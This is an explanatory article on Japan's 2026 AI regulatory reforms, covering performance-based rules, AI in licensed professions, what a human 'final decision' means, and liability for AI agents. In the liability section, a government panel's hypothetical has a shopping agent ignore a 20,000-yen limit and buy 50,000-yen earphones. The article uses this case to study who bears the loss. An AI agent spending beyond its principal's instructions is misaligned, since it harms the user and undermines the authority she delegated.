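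A rule might require an engineer to examine every bridge from close enough to touch it. A performance rule might instead require an inspection to find 95% of cracks above a certain width, whether it is done by an engineer, a drone or both. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this standard, a drone system would have to find about 60 known cracks without missing one. Probably few engineers have taken such a test, and some might fail it.

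Performance rules are harder to enforce. A regulator can quickly check whether an engineer signed a report, but has to run tests to learn whether the inspection works. Ochiai and colleagues accept this. They want new or stricter rules where the risks call for them, and stronger enforcement, so they do not present their proposal as deregulation. They consider current enforcement in Japan's digital and AI sectors inadequate in some respects. They also suggest clarifying what people must do to supervise AI agents, and what records companies must keep so that an auditor can reconstruct an agent's actions.

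The proposal depends on test data that existing rules can prevent companies from collecting. A company needs a trial to show that its system is safe, but the ministry may refuse to permit the trial without that evidence. Japan has a regulatory sandbox that, like Utah's, permits limited trials in such cases. A minister told Parliament in April that companies waited about eight months on average between first asking for advice and receiving approval. An AI developer may replace its model in that time, in which case the trial would begin with an outdated system.

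### The "best mix" and the licensed professions

The new AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council first met on 22 October. Kihara told ministers to prepare rules for the "best mix" of AI and people, recheck the analogue rules, and produce a plan by year-end to quickly ease labour shortages, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

A draft principle from November makes the phrase more specific. Under the principle, organisations should use a technology by default once someone has confirmed that it is at least as accurate and safe as people. Users should be able to find out that AI is involved and get help from a person where necessary. People who cannot or do not want to use AI must still receive the services they need.

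This is close to a performance rule for the whole of government, and it has the same difficulty. An office must measure how accurate its staff are before it can know that AI is as accurate. Even if AI and staff are equally accurate on average, their errors may affect different people. Promising a human alternative also limits the saving, because the office has to keep enough trained staff for everyone who asks for one.

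An expert panel under the council began work on 24 November. Its 12 members are examining work that the law reserves for people with a licence or other qualification. The Digital Agency's papers divide this work into seven kinds:

- drafting documents
- judging and evaluating
- certifying and auditing
- advising
- representing people and acting as an intermediary
- managing and supervising
- physical work

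Software on a screen could assist with or take over the first five, but it would also need cameras, robots or other equipment for managing, supervising and physical work. According to the papers, AI may be able to replace people in such work, but this calls for caution because the restrictions protect lives, property and trust in institutions.

Under the papers' approach, whether using AI breaks the rules depends largely on who uses it. A tax accountant who drafts a return with AI is unlikely to break them, but a company that sells the public an AI replacement for a tax accountant probably risks doing so. The company could be liable even if the customer operates the software herself, because the law may treat her use as the company's own act.

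The Justice Ministry had already drawn such a line for legal work. Article 72 of the Attorney Act bars people who are not lawyers from handling legal cases for payment. Under guidelines from August 2026, AI services for businesses may generally research the law, draft and check documents, and support internal investigations, if their providers haven't designed them for disputes and take steps to prevent misuse. A service that writes court filings or settlement agreements generally falls under the ban. Because the test is whether a dispute exists or is almost unavoidable, the ban would still apply if software became better than most lawyers at writing court filings.

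### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

The panel's other subject is liability. In its example, a shopper tells an AI agent to buy a pair of earphones for no more than 20,000 yen and gives it authority to pay. The agent orders a pair for 50,000 yen and the shop accepts. One company developed the ordering function and another supplied the agent, so the loss could fall on either company, the shop, or the shopper.

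If the shopper had sent a friend, the Civil Code would bind her to what he bought within her instructions, and might also bind her to a purchase that exceeded them if the shop had good reason to believe he had her authority. But an AI agent cannot hold legal rights or duties, so it is uncertain how far these rules apply. The panel is also considering product liability, insurance and logs that would show what the agent did. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister, said the aim was to avoid a "vacuum of responsibility" (Jiji Press, *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*, 2026). This is similar to the responsibility gap that Matthias described in 2004.

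Requiring the shopper to approve every purchase would have prevented the loss if she had read the price. A 20,000-yen limit in the payment system would have prevented it without anyone's approval.

### What a "final decision" could mean

The council's interim report, compiled on 7 December, calls for redesigning AI-related rules, but humans are to make final decisions and bear final responsibility, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt to Draw Up AI, Digital Reform Principles* (2026). The government will examine more than 16,000 regulations and ordinances to see whether AI could take over checks that people now make in person or by eye. It plans to present a policy for this review by March 2027. An accompanying action plan sets numerical targets for the effects of AI and digital technology in medicine, nursing and construction.

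Whether AI can do the checking while people keep the final decision depends on what counts as a final decision. Suppose engineers spend four hours visiting and inspecting each of 1,000 bridges, or 4,000 hours in all. If a drone photographs the bridges instead, AI can look for faults in the pictures, and it flags 100 bridges. An engineer needs half an hour to study the pictures of one bridge.

| What "final decision" means | What engineers do | Engineers' time | Who passes a bridge with no flagged fault |
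|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every result | Study the pictures of all 1,000 bridges | 500 hours | An engineer |
| Deciding what to do about suspected faults | Study the pictures of the 100 flagged bridges | 50 hours | The AI |
| Setting the standard and answering for the results | Study a random 50, while the AI orders repairs | 25 hours | The AI |

The table leaves out the drone crew's time and any return visits. Even so, the two aims are compatible here. Ending the site visits saves 3,500 of the 4,000 hours, and an engineer still approves every result. Letting the AI pass the other 900 bridges without an engineer's approval saves only 450 more. The aims are also compatible under many rules that keep a manager on site, because she can work from a control room and still make the rare decision that the job requires.

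The aims conflict where most of the work is judging. A radiologist who reads screening images or an official who reads benefit claims has no long trip to eliminate. If they have to approve every result, AI can save them only reading time.

When AI finds no faults in a bridge and no engineer looks at the pictures, that result is in practice the final decision until the next inspection. If a ministry required people to decide only on suspected faults, nobody would have decided that the other 900 bridges were safe, even though the ministry could say that humans still decide. Any bridge with a missed crack would be among those 900. The review policy should therefore state whether a clean result counts as a decision.

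### Why a doctor must make the diagnosis

Article 17 of Japan's Medical Practitioners Act allows only doctors to practise medicine. The Act dates from 1948 and does not mention software. In December 2018 the health ministry issued a notice on how Article 17 applies to AI. Under the notice, a doctor who uses a program to support diagnosis or treatment is still the one who diagnoses and treats, and bears responsibility for the final judgement. Diagnostic software generally also needs approval as a medical device under a separate law.

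This leaves AI a large role. It may analyze an X-ray first, mark a suspicious area, suggest a diagnosis and draft the report. The doctor may work remotely and agree with the software every time. The notice sets no minimum reading time and does not require her to form her own view first, although a patient could sue her for careless work. But Article 17 rules out a service in which software diagnoses a patient without a doctor taking part.

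Public screening programmes are stricter and have at least two doctors read each image. The government is considering allowing one, and plans to test ways of working that include AI. Like the Swedish breast screening trial, a move to one doctor could save at most half of the readings. It would not require a change to Article 17, because a doctor would still read every image. Letting AI clear images without a doctor would require a new law or a new interpretation of what it means to practise medicine.

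Under the 2018 notice, a "final judgement" establishes who is responsible but not how much that person must do, so it can involve very little. If the council uses "final decision" in the same sense, a ministry could let AI do nearly all the checking as long as someone signed the result. That would save the most labour, but the signature would not show that anyone had reviewed it.

### Human judgement in the business guidelines

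For AI in business generally, the government relies on its voluntary AI Guidelines for Business. Version 1.2, published on 31 March 2026, added provisions on AI agents and on physical AI such as self-driving vehicles and mobile robots. Summaries differ on whether it makes human approval mandatory.

A Japanese law firm's account in the Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026) supports the weaker reading. An appendix lists "mechanisms that incorporate human judgment" among the matters companies should attend to, along with giving a system only the permissions it needs. Such a mechanism could be prior approval, but it could also be a supervisor with a stop button or a review at the end of the day. The guidelines also define physical AI as a system that acts "without human intervention", which would be an odd definition if a person had to approve each action.

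The guidelines recommend matching precautions to the level of risk. A care home could let a robot deliver laundry unattended but require a care worker's approval before it lifts a resident. Limited permissions would protect residents without depending on anyone's attention, for instance by keeping the laundry robot out of the room where the home stores medicines. A member of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's guidelines panel had recommended minimal permissions in February because agents keep running without human involvement.

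### Whether approval rules are the main obstacle

Few workplaces in understaffed sectors use generative AI. Adoption is 8.9% in health, care and welfare, and 12.4% in logistics and transport, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026).

Approval rules could be one reason for the low adoption, if managers expect little benefit from software whose work someone must check. But a lot of work in these sectors needs no licence. A care home can draft its staff rota with AI, and a haulage company can plan routes, without a professional's approval. The 8.9% figure means that only about one organisation in eleven has adopted generative AI for any use, including those that need no approval. The figures do not cover other kinds of AI, such as image analysis, which matter more for inspections.

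Skills and money appear to be wider obstacles. Most AI users in Japan have had no training from their company, and OECD surveys of employers in seven other countries found that cost and a lack of skills were the main barriers to adoption. At the council's October meeting, experts asked for financial help for local governments that want to introduce AI (日本時事新聞, *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明*, 2026).

Some rules hold AI back without requiring a human decision. The Digital Agency's papers mention procedures that require a new review after every performance update, and public contracts that pay suppliers according to the labour they use. A supplier with such a contract loses income by automating its work. Ochiai and colleagues add that it can take years to establish whether a new AI service complies with existing law. Uncertainty about what the law permits may delay a company more than the law does.

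In a few jobs, the requirement for a person is clearly the obstacle. Before a property transaction, a licensed agent has to explain the important terms to the customer. AI can now read them aloud, but this saves the agent no time because she must be present while it does so. The government plans to clarify when she may be absent. Rules that limit an engineer to one construction site have a similar effect, because even perfect software would not let the engineer cover a second.

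Relaxing such rules may move risk onto workers. If an engineer supervises five sites instead of one, and each is as dangerous as before, she will be responsible for five times as many accidents. In Japan prosecutors can charge individuals, but not companies, with causing death through professional negligence, so keeping "final responsibility" with humans could expose her to a criminal conviction for a fault she had little chance of noticing. Some workers may lose their jobs. Ochiai and colleagues argue that protecting particular occupations too strongly would harm workers as a whole in the long run. They want the reforms to come with a safety net and help changing jobs.

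The policy for reviewing the 16,000 rules is due by March 2027, but the liability panel expects to report in June at the earliest. Ministries may start deciding which checks AI can take over before the government has settled who is liable when one of those checks fails.
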